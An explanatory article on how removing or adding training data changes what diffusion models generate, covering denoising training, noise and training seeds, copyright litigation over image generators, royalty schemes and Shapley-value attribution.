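# How removing or adding training data changes what a diffusion model generates

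## How a diffusion model learns from images and generates new ones

A diffusion model generates an output, such as an image, by starting with random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. It learns to do this from a training set, which can hold a few hundred images or around a billion. Suppose a model trained on paintings has generated a new one. Would that painting look the same if one artist's works had been left out of the training set?

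In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) built a model from separately trained parts, using public-domain art by 744 artists. They printed one generated picture beside 744 others, each showing what the model would have generated from the same random noise if a different artist's work had been left out of its training data. To make each of these without training another model, they dropped the parts whose training data included that artist's work.

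To state the question exactly, we need to know how a diffusion model learns from a painting and what besides the training data determines which image it generates.

### Adding noise and predicting it

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. Call the list $x_0$. Training starts by spoiling it: the program draws a second list $e$ of the same length, each entry an independent draw from the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and mixes the two:

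$$x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t e$$

The number $t$ runs from 1 to some maximum $T$ and sets the noise level. As $t$ grows, the image's weight $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, and the noise's weight $s_t$ rises so that $a_t^2 + s_t^2 = 1$. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), the first work to get high-quality images from the method, used $T = 1000$. At step 250 of its schedule, the image and the noise have nearly equal weights, about 0.72 and 0.69. At step 500 the weights are about 0.28 and 0.96, and by step 1000 the image's weight is about 0.006. The formula gives the noisy image at any $t$ directly, so the program doesn't have to add the noise step by step.

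The denoiser is a neural network that takes $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise $e$. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights, written together as $\theta$. A small research model of faces may have 7.6 million, a current text-to-image model 5 to 8 billion. Write the denoiser's prediction as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the image, because rearranging the mixing formula gives an estimate of the clean image:

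$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - s_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{a_t}$$

At high noise levels, many different images could have produced the same $x_t$, and the prediction with the smallest expected error is their average. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that this averaging makes the estimates blurry. Some newer models predict a velocity, the direction in which to move $x_t$, instead of predicting the noise as older ones do. Lai and colleagues treat the two as versions of one underlying process.

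### Loss, gradient and the training objective

A loss is a single number for how wrong a prediction is. Here it is the squared error: subtract the predicted noise from the true noise, square each entry of the difference and add up the squares. Averaging over all noise levels and all draws of $e$ gives the loss on one training example $x$:

$$\ell(\theta, x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,e}\,\big\| e - \epsilon_\theta(a_t x + s_t e,\; t) \big\|^2$$

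Training looks for the parameters that make this small on average over the $N$ examples in the training set. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, write the objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell(\theta, x_n)$$

Each training image has exactly one term in this sum and influences the model through that term. Removing an artist's fifty paintings, for example, deletes fifty terms, and a different $\theta$ will then minimise the remaining sum.

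Training minimises the loss using its gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter went up slightly while the others stayed fixed. For example, if a model has a single parameter, $\theta = 3$, and a loss of $(\theta - 5)^2$, the loss is 4 and the gradient is $2(\theta - 5) = -4$, so raising the parameter lowers the loss. A step of 0.1 times the gradient, in the opposite direction, moves the parameter to 3.4 and the loss to 2.56. Training a diffusion model repeats this kind of step many times with millions or billions of parameters. In Ho and colleagues' procedure, the program draws a training image at random, draws $t$ and $e$, computes the gradient of the squared error, takes a small step against it and starts again. In practice, each step uses a small batch of images.

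A painting changes the parameters directly only when the training program selects it. It keeps affecting them indirectly, because every later gradient, for every other image, is computed at parameters that the painting has already shifted. No group of parameters belongs to any one image. Dai and Gifford describe the training data and the parameters as causally entangled, and conclude that completely removing a unit of data from an ordinary model requires retraining it from scratch.

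### From noise to picture

Once training is over the parameters stay fixed. Generation begins with $x_T$, a list of pure Gaussian noise, and works down from $t = T$ to $t = 1$. Each step does the following:

1. Run the denoiser on $x_t$ to get a prediction of the noise in it.
2. Turn that prediction into an estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the finished image, with the formula above.
3. Mix the estimate with noise again, at the next lower level, to get $x_{t-1}$.

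The noise in the third step can be the noise just predicted, or fresh noise, or some of each. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote the choice into one formula, which in the notation used here reads

$$x_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{s_{t-1}^2 - \sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \sigma_t z$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it goes in. One setting of $\sigma_t$ gives back the sampler of Ho and colleagues. With $\sigma_t = 0$ no fresh noise enters at all, and the starting noise alone fixes the picture. The choice requires no retraining, because $\sigma_t$ plays no part in the loss.

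Early steps settle the broad layout and later ones fill in detail. Ho and colleagues ran the denoiser 1,000 times per image. Song and colleagues showed that the same trained network can skip most of the noise levels and still produce good images 10 to 50 times faster. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested four current diffusion models, which take 30 to 50 steps.

### Text prompts and latent diffusion

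In a text-to-image model, each training example is an image with its caption, and the denoiser has a third input $c$, the text. A separate network, the text encoder, converts the words into a set of vectors. The denoiser uses these vectors through cross-attention: at each location in the image, it compares its internal features with every text vector and takes in a weighted mix, giving the most weight to the vectors that match best. The loss is otherwise unchanged. To generate an image, the user supplies a prompt as $c$ at every step, whereas a model without text input has only the noise it starts from.

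Most users want the prompt to count for more than it would by default. The usual device is classifier-free guidance. As *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) sets out, the training program discards the caption at random some of the time, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without text. During generation the sampler runs the network both ways and combines the results:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

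At $\gamma = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $\gamma = 1$ the model follows it normally. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains that above 1, each step also moves away from what the model would have predicted without a prompt. Conde and colleagues ran SDXL, an open text-to-image model, at $\gamma = 7.5$, which gives the unprompted prediction a weight of −6.5. That prediction draws on the whole training set, whatever the captions. An artist's work can therefore affect the picture even when the prompt does not name the artist and has nothing to do with the artist's subjects.

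*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the latent diffusion model. An encoder network first compresses each training image into a much shorter list of numbers, and the denoiser works only on such lists, both in training and in generation. A decoder network then expands the finished list into a full-size image in a single pass.

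The encoder and decoder have their own training set, and developers train them once and reuse them for many diffusion models. An image left out of the denoiser's training set may therefore still have helped shape the decoder.

### Why the probability of an image is hard to compute

It seems natural to ask how probable a given painting is under the model, and how much less probable it would be without the artist. (For continuous pixel values the right word is probability density.) But diffusion models are built for sampling, and this number is hard to get out of them. A sampler that adds fresh noise can reach the same final image along endlessly many paths $x_T, x_{T-1}, \dots, x_1$. The probability of any one path is a product of simple Gaussian terms. The probability of the image is the total over all the paths that end in it:

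$$p_\theta(x_0) = \int p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

For a 32-by-32 colour image and 1,000 steps, that is an integral over some three million variables.

The standard way round is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a quantity that one can estimate and that never exceeds the logarithm of the true probability. Take the image, add noise to it step by step, and record the path. Let $q$ be the probability of that path under the noising process, and $p_\theta(x_{0:T})$ the probability that the model would produce the same path in reverse, ending in the image. The ELBO is the average logarithm of their ratio:

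$$\log p_\theta(x_0) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)}\right]$$

The bound holds because the average of the ratio is $p_\theta(x_0)$, and the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average.

Ho and colleagues showed that each term of the ELBO, apart from those for the two ends of the path, reduces to the squared error of the noise prediction at level $t$, times a weight that depends on $t$. Without the weights, the sum of these errors is the training loss. The loss on an image and its ELBO therefore contain the same errors in different proportions. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, training with the ELBO's weights gave a slightly better bound than training without them (3.70 bits per colour value against 3.75), but much worse images. Their Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics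 of generated images are from those of real ones, was 13.51 against 3.17.

If the sampler adds no fresh noise and its steps become vanishingly small, each starting point follows a single smooth path to its image. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) shows how to use that path to compute the exact likelihood of any image under this deterministic sampler. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) notes that the likelihood under the random sampler still cannot be computed exactly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues say that the gradient of the exact likelihood is awkward to work with, and they mostly use the loss or the ELBO instead.

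### The noise seed and the training seed

Software produces random numbers with a generator that starts from an integer called the seed, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. A diffusion model uses random numbers in both training and generation, and the two uses must be kept separate.

The noise seed is the random noise from which one output is generated. For example, *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) compares ways of applying guidance in Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, two families of latent diffusion models, using a separate seed for each prompt. For a 256-by-256 image, the seed determines the 16 × 32 × 32 numbers the sampler starts from, which are its only random input. Every guidance method starts from the same noise for a given prompt, so any difference between the resulting pictures comes from the method.

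If a sampler adds fresh noise during generation, fixing the starting noise is not enough to reproduce an image. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) generated pairs of faces and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for matching images and near 0 for unrelated ones. Pairs that shared the noise added during generation averaged 0.91, while pairs that did not averaged 0.02. Among pairs that shared the added noise, also sharing the starting noise made little difference (0.93, compared with 0.89 when it differed). Anyone who fixed only the starting noise in that sampler would get a different face each time and might mistake the change for an effect of the training data.

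Conde and colleagues found that with a fixed noise seed, an exact rerun reproduces an image bit for bit, but generating it in a batch with others, or on a different type of graphics processor, can change it. Batching changed every SDXL image, but only by about two levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The change was plainly visible for one diffusion model run at 8-bit precision. Batching has this effect because the hardware adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch size, which changes how the sums are rounded.

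The training seed determines the random choices made in training, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data, but also the noise levels and noise drawn for each image. *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) trained each of its video models three times on the same data, changing only this seed, because a single run could turn out well or badly by luck. Conde and colleagues cite work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the initial parameters led to a vastly different final model.

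To test how the artist's paintings affect a generated picture, we can train one model on all the paintings and a second, from scratch, on all but the artist's. We then give both models the same prompt and noise seed, run them on the same hardware, and compare the two pictures. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with the artist, since two models trained on identical paintings with different training seeds can also produce different pictures. Reusing the training seed doesn't fully solve this, because removing paintings changes which images the program selects at each training step.

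## Who asks what would change, and for what purpose

To compare a picture made with an artist's paintings in the training set and one made without them, someone first has to decide what to take out, which output to look at and what counts as a difference. Write $D$ for the training set, $U$ for the unit and $\theta(D)$ for the parameters that training on $D$ produces. The measurement $m$ is the quantity whose change we want to know, such as the loss on one picture. The influence of removing $U$ is then

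$$m\big(\theta(D \setminus U)\big) - m\big(\theta(D)\big)$$

where $D \setminus U$ is the training set without the unit. Photographers, record labels and engineers choose $U$ and $m$ differently, and a good answer for one of them can be useless to another.

### Rights holders and courts

EVOX Productions photographs cars and licenses the pictures to dealers and car websites. On 2 July 2026 it sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face over the image generator Stable Diffusion. EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) contains separate claims about training and about outputs.

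EVOX's training claim is about copying. It alleges that the developers trained Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion captioned image links, and that the English part of the list, with two billion links, includes links to at least 103,957 of EVOX's photographs. Since the list holds only links, EVOX argues, anyone who trained on it must have downloaded the pictures first. If so, the developers made those copies whether or not the photographs affected any output. EVOX therefore has to show membership, meaning that its work was in the training set, rather than influence. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) reports that for music, the evidence from any single recording is weak when the training set is large and varied, but pooling the evidence across an artist's whole collection works. A positive result would still not tell the artist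 whether the collection changed any of the songs the model generates.

The output claim does raise the question of influence. EVOX printed its photograph of a 2021 Ford Explorer beside images of the same car from the Stability, Runway and DeviantArt tools. It claims only a combination of the photograph's features as its own: the camera at the height of the top of the wheel wells, the car turned to a particular angle, soft-edged shadows underneath, and grey reflections along the side. The question is whether the same prompt and noise seed would still produce a car with that combination of features if the developers had trained the model without EVOX's photographs.

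The answer may depend on whether one photograph or all of EVOX's photographs are removed. Removing only the Explorer photograph would leave 103,956 others that, by EVOX's own account, share the same combination, so the generated car would probably look much the same. Removing all of them would be a more serious test, but they make up only about one in 19,000 of the English links, and the model may have learned some of the same features from other photographers' studio shots of cars. Side-by-side pictures can't settle the question, because a model trained without EVOX's photographs might produce the same resemblance.

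US copyright protects the way a work expresses an idea, but not the idea itself, so a single score for "influence" may mix protected expression with unprotected ideas. *ARIA* (2026), a framework for checking attribution in music generators, therefore gives separate scores for five aspects of written music and three of audio. In the EVOX case, a comparable measurement would score camera height, angle and shadows, but not whether the model had learned what a Ford Explorer looks like.

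Stability AI disputes the output claim on this point. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), the company argued on 12 October that EVOX is trying to protect a photographic "look" and not expression. It also argued that EVOX sued too late and that training on the photographs was fair use, a US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Runway and DeviantArt add that they did not train the model. That may matter for liability, but if DeviantArt's service runs Stable Diffusion unaltered, as DeviantArt maintains, any influence the photographs had on the model also affects the images the service generates. The court had not ruled by mid-October, and the hearing is due on 11 January 2027. EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement* (2026), filed on 30 July, opened a separate case against Midjourney.

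Artists brought the first copyright class action against image-generation companies in January 2023. Their original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) called Stable Diffusion a "21st-Century Collage Tool". Training mixes the effects of all the images in the same parameters, so someone has to test whether an output depends on a particular image. In a literal collage, removing a source image would remove whatever had been cut from it. The case now proceeds against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026 and the class certification and summary judgment hearing is scheduled for 29 September 2027. The court has not set a trial date.

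Getty Images (2025) accuses Stability AI of copying more than 12 million of its photographs. On 23 April 2026 a federal judge in California let most of the suit go ahead, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). That ruling decides only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough to support the claims. Knowing Machines' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* describes how Getty set one of its photographs beside a generated image that carried a distorted version of the Getty watermark. The watermark is strong evidence that the model learned from watermarked Getty pictures, but much weaker evidence about the photograph Getty chose, because the model could have picked up the mark from others.

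Disney, Universal and several related studios sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025, and Midjourney filed its answer on 6 August, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's tracker. For a film studio, the sensible unit to remove would often be every image of a character, since removing one still from a film leaves all the others in the training data.

None of the orders described here decides whether an output depended on a particular work. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggests that Dai and Gifford's finding of attribution decay could disrupt such cases. Attribution decay means that any one unit of training data has less effect as the training set grows.

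### Artists and licensors dividing a payment

Suppose a music service sets aside one dollar for the people whose recordings shaped a generated song. To divide it, the service needs to know each catalogue's share of the training data's total effect on the song, not just which recordings mattered. The shares have to add up to one. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes a royalty scheme of this kind, which would pay for causal influence. The main obstacle is that measuring this influence directly requires retraining the model on many subsets of the data.

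Leave-one-out would not give usable shares even if retraining required no compute. If two catalogues contained near-identical recordings of a drum pattern that no other catalogue had, removing either one would hardly change the generated song, because the model could still learn the pattern from the other. The pattern would disappear only if both were removed. A service that paid by leave-one-out would therefore give both owners almost nothing for something only they had supplied. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a contributor's effect over different combinations of the others, does produce shares that sum to the whole.

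Influence can also be negative, which is a problem for royalties. For a picture generated by a model trained on a collection of artworks, Mlodozeniec and colleagues list training images whose removal they predict would lower the loss on that picture, meaning the model would fit it better without them. Royalties based on influence would charge the owners of those images, which would be odd. A scheme could set their shares to zero, but it would then have to rescale everyone else's.

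*ARIA* found that some attribution methods gave nearly the same top-ranked training tracks for every generated song tested. A service that relied on such poor estimates to pay rights holders would keep paying the same few.

Some payment schemes avoid the question of training influence. A service could split the money in fixed proportions. Or, if users supply a recording as input, the service could log it and pay its owner. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) calls the second approach input-based attribution. The log identifies that recording exactly, but doesn't cover the recordings the developer used to train the model.

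### Users who want to know what a song draws on

People who generate music may want to credit its sources or avoid copying someone by accident. Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues (2026), in *AI-tribution*, built an interface that shows users of a music generator which training songs are most similar to the generated piece and provides material about those songs and their artists. They tried it with 26 musicians, media makers and music listeners in 30-minute sessions.

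The researchers wanted to study three situations: the generator repeats a memorised training song, produces something similar to training songs, or produces something unlike them. The tool worked, but generators make near-copies too rarely for every participant to encounter one in half an hour. The researchers therefore ran the experiment as a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which experimenters secretly arrange what participants take to be the system's own response.

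Participants responded very positively to the tool and used it to engage more deeply with the related music, though the groups differed in how they would use it. Because the study had few participants and short sessions, it is better evidence that users want the information than that they would keep using the tool for months.

Participants saw which songs resembled the generated music, not which ones influenced it. Two of the researchers had worked on such searches before, in *Exploring Musical Roots* by Barnett, Flores García and Pardo. That paper looked for related songs using audio embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from recordings so that similar recordings get similar lists. This kind of search doesn't test what the generator would have produced without the song it finds. That song may share a chord sequence with hundreds of others, and the model could have learned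 the sequence from any of them. A recording might also help a model learn how a snare drum sounds without resembling the finished piece in any way a listener would notice.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* likewise treats similarity as insufficient to establish how a training work influenced an output, but useful for finding reproduced works, whatever system generated the music. A long, near-exact copy is hard to explain unless the model learned from the original or another copy of it. Similarity is therefore most informative about influence when the output is a near-exact copy, which generators seldom produce.

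### People who appear in the data

Someone who appears in training photographs may ask whether a particular generated face depends on those photographs. The question is then whether the face would still be recognisable, with the same prompt and noise seed, if every image showing the person were removed from the training set, including those that friends or news agencies took. These images can be hard to find because captions often don't name the people in a picture.

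Someone worried about their privacy usually wants to know whether *any* prompt and noise seed would produce a recognisable likeness of them, and whether that would stop if the developer left their photographs out of the training data. If one noise seed in 10,000 produces their face, removing the photographs may barely change the average picture, even though it removes the picture they object to. The measurement should therefore be of the closest likeness the model can produce, which is difficult to find because nobody can try every prompt and seed.

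Even a close likeness would not prove that the image depended on the person's photographs. A model trained without any photographs of someone can generate a similar face by combining features it learned from other people. If the likeness arose that way, leaving out the person's photographs would not prevent it.

### Developers with a fault to remove

A developer often starts with a bad output and has to search for the training images behind it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give this as one reason for attribution, since a developer who can identify those images may be able to remove them.

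For the distorted watermark, the developer wants to know which group of training images, if left out, would do most to stop the mark from appearing without making other pictures worse. EVOX Productions points out that LAION-5B came with a score for each link, giving the likelihood that the image carried a watermark or similar mark, and alleges that the companies could have used it to exclude such images. The obvious group to leave out is therefore every image above a chosen score. If the mark still appears after retraining without them, the developer can lower the threshold and try again.

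A ranking can be enough for a developer choosing which group of training data to remove to prevent a bad output. Suppose that removing group A, B or C would raise the loss on that output by 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. A method that scores the groups 40, 3 and 2 gets the sizes of the effects badly wrong, but it ranks them correctly, so the developer still makes the best choice by removing A. The same scores would cause errors in a royalty scheme that pays each group's owner in proportion to its score. B's owner would get about 7% of the money instead of the third that the true effects imply.

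*GUDA*, a method for image generators, ranks whole groups of training data, such as artistic styles or object categories. For each group, it estimates how much less likely the model would be to generate a given image if that group had been missing from training. A developer can check the top-ranked group by retraining once without it, which takes a lot of compute for a large model but far less than retraining for every group.

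### Developers deciding what to buy or add

For a developer considering an archive of photographs, the unit is not yet in the training set. The change of interest is

$$m\big(\theta(D \cup U)\big) - m\big(\theta(D)\big)$$

where $D \cup U$ is the training set with the archive added. Here $m$ would normally be an average over many outputs that matter to the developer, such as the quality of generated cars across a fixed list of prompts. No single picture could justify the purchase.

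The same archive can be worth a lot to one developer and almost nothing to another, because its effect depends on what $D$ already contains. A developer with plenty of studio photographs of cars might gain more from amateur pictures of cars in the rain than from more studio shots. If two archives overlap heavily, buying the second may add little. A developer who already has the photographs also gains little by paying for them. EVOX Productions complains that 225 of its pictures are in Stanford Cars, a dataset free to download from Hugging Face, and that this leaves AI developers no incentive to license them.

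A developer choosing between two archives at the same price only needs to rank them by how much they would improve the model. To decide whether either is worth buying, the developer has to estimate the size of the improvement, preferably from a sample before paying for the rest.

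## What it means to remove or add training data

The effect of a unit of training data depends on the base set, meaning everything else the model trains on. We write $\Delta(U \mid S)$ for the change in the measurement when we add a unit $U$ to a base set $S$ that doesn't contain it.

Removing $U$ from the full training set $D$ compares the same two models as adding $U$ to $D \setminus U$, but in reverse, so it changes the measurement by $-\Delta(U \mid D \setminus U)$. Adding a second copy of $U$ to $D$ can have a very different effect, because $D$ already contains $U$.

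### Choosing the unit and the base set

The effect of removing fifty paintings together usually differs from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, because the model learns overlapping things from them. *GUDA* therefore scores whole groups directly. Its groups can't overlap, so a Monet can't be in both a group for its painter and a group for its style.

The base set is easy to misjudge when a model trains in two stages. For Stable Diffusion, *GUDA* starts every retraining from the same pretrained model and leaves the group out of the further training only. If the pretraining data contained Impressionist paintings, the model retrained without Impressionism was still trained on them. The result measures only the effect of the additional Impressionist paintings, which could be near zero if the pretrained model already generated the style well. To find out what the model would generate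 if it had never been trained on an artist's paintings, a developer would have to remove them from both stages.

### Deleting an image, blanking it or lowering its weight

These operations differ even for a model that only computes an average. Suppose the training set is the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the model has one parameter $\theta$, and the loss on a number $x$ is $(\theta - x)^2$. The average loss is smallest when $\theta$ is the mean, 5.

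Deleting the 9 moves $\theta$ to 3. Replacing it with a 0 moves $\theta$ to 2, because a 0 affects the parameter like any other number. Similarly, if fifty grey rectangles replace an artist's fifty paintings, the model will learn to generate grey rectangles. If the captions stay, it will learn to associate the artist's name with them, so the result won't show what the model would generate without the artist's work. Using another artist's pictures as replacements keeps the training set the same size, but the result then combines the effects of removing one artist and adding another.

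Lowering the weight of the 9 gives intermediate results. At half weight, $\theta$ is 4.2. At zero weight it is 3, the same as after deletion. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the loss with a reduced weight on example $k$ as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta, x_k), \qquad 0 \le \varepsilon \le \tfrac{1}{N}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the training example counts in full, and at $\varepsilon = 1/N$ its term disappears. Because the weight can change gradually, we can compute how fast the parameters start to move as it falls. In the numerical example, $\theta$ starts to fall at a rate of 4 per unit of $\varepsilon$. Continuing at that rate until $\varepsilon = 1/3$ would give 3.67, but the true value is 3. Influence functions use this kind of extrapolation, which is more reliable when the unit is a small part of a large training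 set.

### Keeping the rest of training the same

Anyone who removes data must also choose how long to train the new model. Suppose the original model trains on 10,000 images in batches of 100 for 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), which takes 10,000 steps. Now suppose 2,000 images are removed. If the new model also trains for 100 epochs, it gets only 8,000 steps and may simply be less well trained. If it trains for 10,000 steps instead, it trains on each remaining image 125 times rather than 100 and may fit those images more closely.

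Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues keep the number of training steps constant in their experiments with small networks, however much data they remove. Fixing the number of steps rather than the number of passes through the data hardly matters when removing one image among 10,000, but when removing a fifth of the data it could explain part of the difference between the two models. Anyone reporting such a result should therefore state which quantity stayed the same.

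Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out that removing an image changes the order of the training data even when the seed is reused, and that training can magnify even a small change in order until the runs with and without the image end in very different regions of the parameter space. Keeping the image in its batches with zero weight would preserve the order, but the missing gradients could still make the runs diverge.

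### When two images can stand in for each other

Suppose the training set contains two identical copies of a photograph of an unusual clock, and a certain prompt and noise seed produce a picture of that clock. Let the measurement be 1 if the clock appears and 0 if it doesn't. The model might be able to learn the clock from either copy alone, or it might need both.

| Change to the training data | Either copy suffices | Both copies needed |
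|---|---|---|
| Leave out one copy | Clock stays | Clock disappears |
| Leave out both copies | Clock disappears | Clock disappears |
| Add a first copy | Clock appears | No change |
| Add a second copy | No change | Clock appears |

The two copies together always have an effect of 1. If either copy is enough, leave-one-out gives each a credit of 0, as with the drum pattern that two catalogues shared. If the model needs both, each gets a credit of 1, so the credits total 2 and a royalty scheme would pay for the clock twice.

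One remedy is to treat a photograph and all its copies as one unit, so that leaving out the unit always removes the clock. This works if someone can find the copies. That is harder with crops and recompressed versions, and harder still with separate photographs of the same clock by different people, since any of those might have been enough for the model to generate the clock. EVOX's car pictures may well present the same problem.

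### Overdetermined causes

Leave-one-out is a version of a philosophical test for causation. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) defined one actual event as causally dependent on another if the first would not have happened without the second. By that definition, the clock depends on neither copy if either one is enough, and on each copy if the model needs both.

Lewis held that causal dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, because a backup could have produced the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins. The first shoots a dictator, and the second, who would otherwise have fired, sees this and holds back. The first assassin is clearly a cause of the death, even though the dictator would have died anyway. Lewis handled such cases with a chain of dependences. The bullet's flight depends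 on the first assassin, and once the bullet is in flight, the death depends on it. No such chain connects the second assassin to the death.

Data collection can produce the same pattern. Suppose a filter discards near-duplicates and keeps whichever of two photographs of the clock it finds first. Leaving out that photograph would change little, because the filter would have kept the other. But the model trained on only one, and Lewis's chain runs from that photograph, through the training steps that used it, to the generated picture.

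The chain doesn't help if both copies stay in the training set, because both changed the parameters and neither was a backup. Philosophers call this symmetrical overdetermination, as when several assassins shoot at once. Lewis set such cases aside in 1973 because he had no firm intuitions about them. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), he acknowledged that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails when causes are redundant.

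Lewis replaced it with a theory that covers small changes to an event as well as its absence. In this theory, one event is linked to another if changing the first slightly would change whether, when or how the second happens. Someone could try this on the training data by tinting one of the two copies of the clock photograph red. The generated clock might come out slightly redder, even though deleting that copy would not have made the clock disappear. A measurement that records only whether the clock appears would not detect this change.

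### Averaging over orders of arrival

People who have to divide a payment need an answer for both copies, whatever the philosophers decide. The Shapley value gets one by averaging over base sets. Put the units in some order, add them one at a time to an empty training set, and credit each unit with the change in the measurement when it arrives. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the notation used here, the formula in Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, becomes, for $n$ units,

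$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus U_i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \Delta(U_i \mid S)$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of base sets of a given size. The formula therefore averages the unit's effect over all base sets of each size, and then averages those results over the sizes.

The two copies of the clock can be added in only two orders, and each copy comes first in one of them. If either copy is enough, the first one added gets 1 and the second gets 0. If both are necessary, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Each copy therefore averages one half in both cases.

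These halves add up to 1. For any set of units, the Shapley values add up to the measurement with all the data minus the measurement for an untrained model. But the halves are no guide to what would happen if one owner withdrew. If the model needs both copies, the clock disappears. If either suffices, it stays, and a developer who wants it gone has to delete both. One can keep this information by reporting the interaction between the copies $A$ and $B$ as well. With $v(S)$ for the measurement after training on $S$ and the other images, it is

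$$v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

This is −1 if either copy suffices and +1 if the model needs both.

The choice of unit also affects Shapley values. Suppose two owners each contribute a copy of the same image, and either copy alone has the same effect as both. One owner then uploads another copy. If each image is a unit, each of the three copies earns a third of the payment, so that owner's share rises from half to two thirds. Both owners still get half if each owner is a unit.

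Another objection is that many of the base sets look nothing like the real training set. With 258 artists, each artist is among the first 26 added in about a tenth of the orders, so about a tenth of the score comes from models trained on at most 25 others. Those models may depend heavily on every artist they have. That may seem fair to someone dividing money among all the artists, but it doesn't help an artist who wants to know what withdrawing would do to the existing model.

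### Shapley values for a diffusion model's contributors

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a model for every subset of the contributors, which means over a million models for 20 contributors and about $5 \times 10^{77}$ for 258. Lin and colleagues instead sampled subsets and fitted the Shapley values to the results by weighted least squares. To avoid training a model from scratch for each subset, they pruned the full model by deleting its smallest weights, then briefly trained the pruned model on the subset.

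They tried this in three settings, with measurements that describe a model's output as a whole:

- A diffusion model trained on 20 classes of small photographs, where each class counted as a contributor. The measurement was the Inception Score, which is high if a classifier recognises each picture with confidence and the pictures cover many classes.
- A latent diffusion model trained on faces of 50 celebrities. The measurement was how evenly its generated faces spread over 20 demographic clusters.
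- Stable Diffusion with further training on Post-Impressionist paintings by 258 artists. They generated 50 pictures, had another model score them for beauty, and took the 90th percentile.

Pruning cut the models' adjustable parameters by 45% to 74%. Each subset then took 10 to 23 minutes, 5 to 19 times faster than retraining.

To test the estimates, Lin and colleagues retrained models from scratch on data from random halves of the contributors. They predicted each model's measurement by adding up the scores of the contributors in its half. They then computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and actual measurements, where 100% means a perfect ranking.

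| Contributors | Shapley estimate | Leave-one-out | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 classes | 61.5% | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| 50 celebrities | 26.3% | −1.2% | 21.7% |
| 258 artists | 61.4% | 3.7% | 24.9% |

The Shapley estimates clearly outperform the other methods for the classes and the artists. For the artists, the best other method was to average the beauty scores of each artist's own paintings, which requires no attribution. For the celebrities, the best other method was to compare pixels between generated and training faces, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the Shapley estimate.

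The comparison is somewhat unfair to leave-one-out because a leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one contributor from the full set, while the test used models trained without half of the contributors. Shapley values suit this test better because they average over base sets of every size. Lin and colleagues also tested subsets with a quarter and three quarters of the contributors and found that their method performed better each time, but even the larger subsets left out many more than one contributor.

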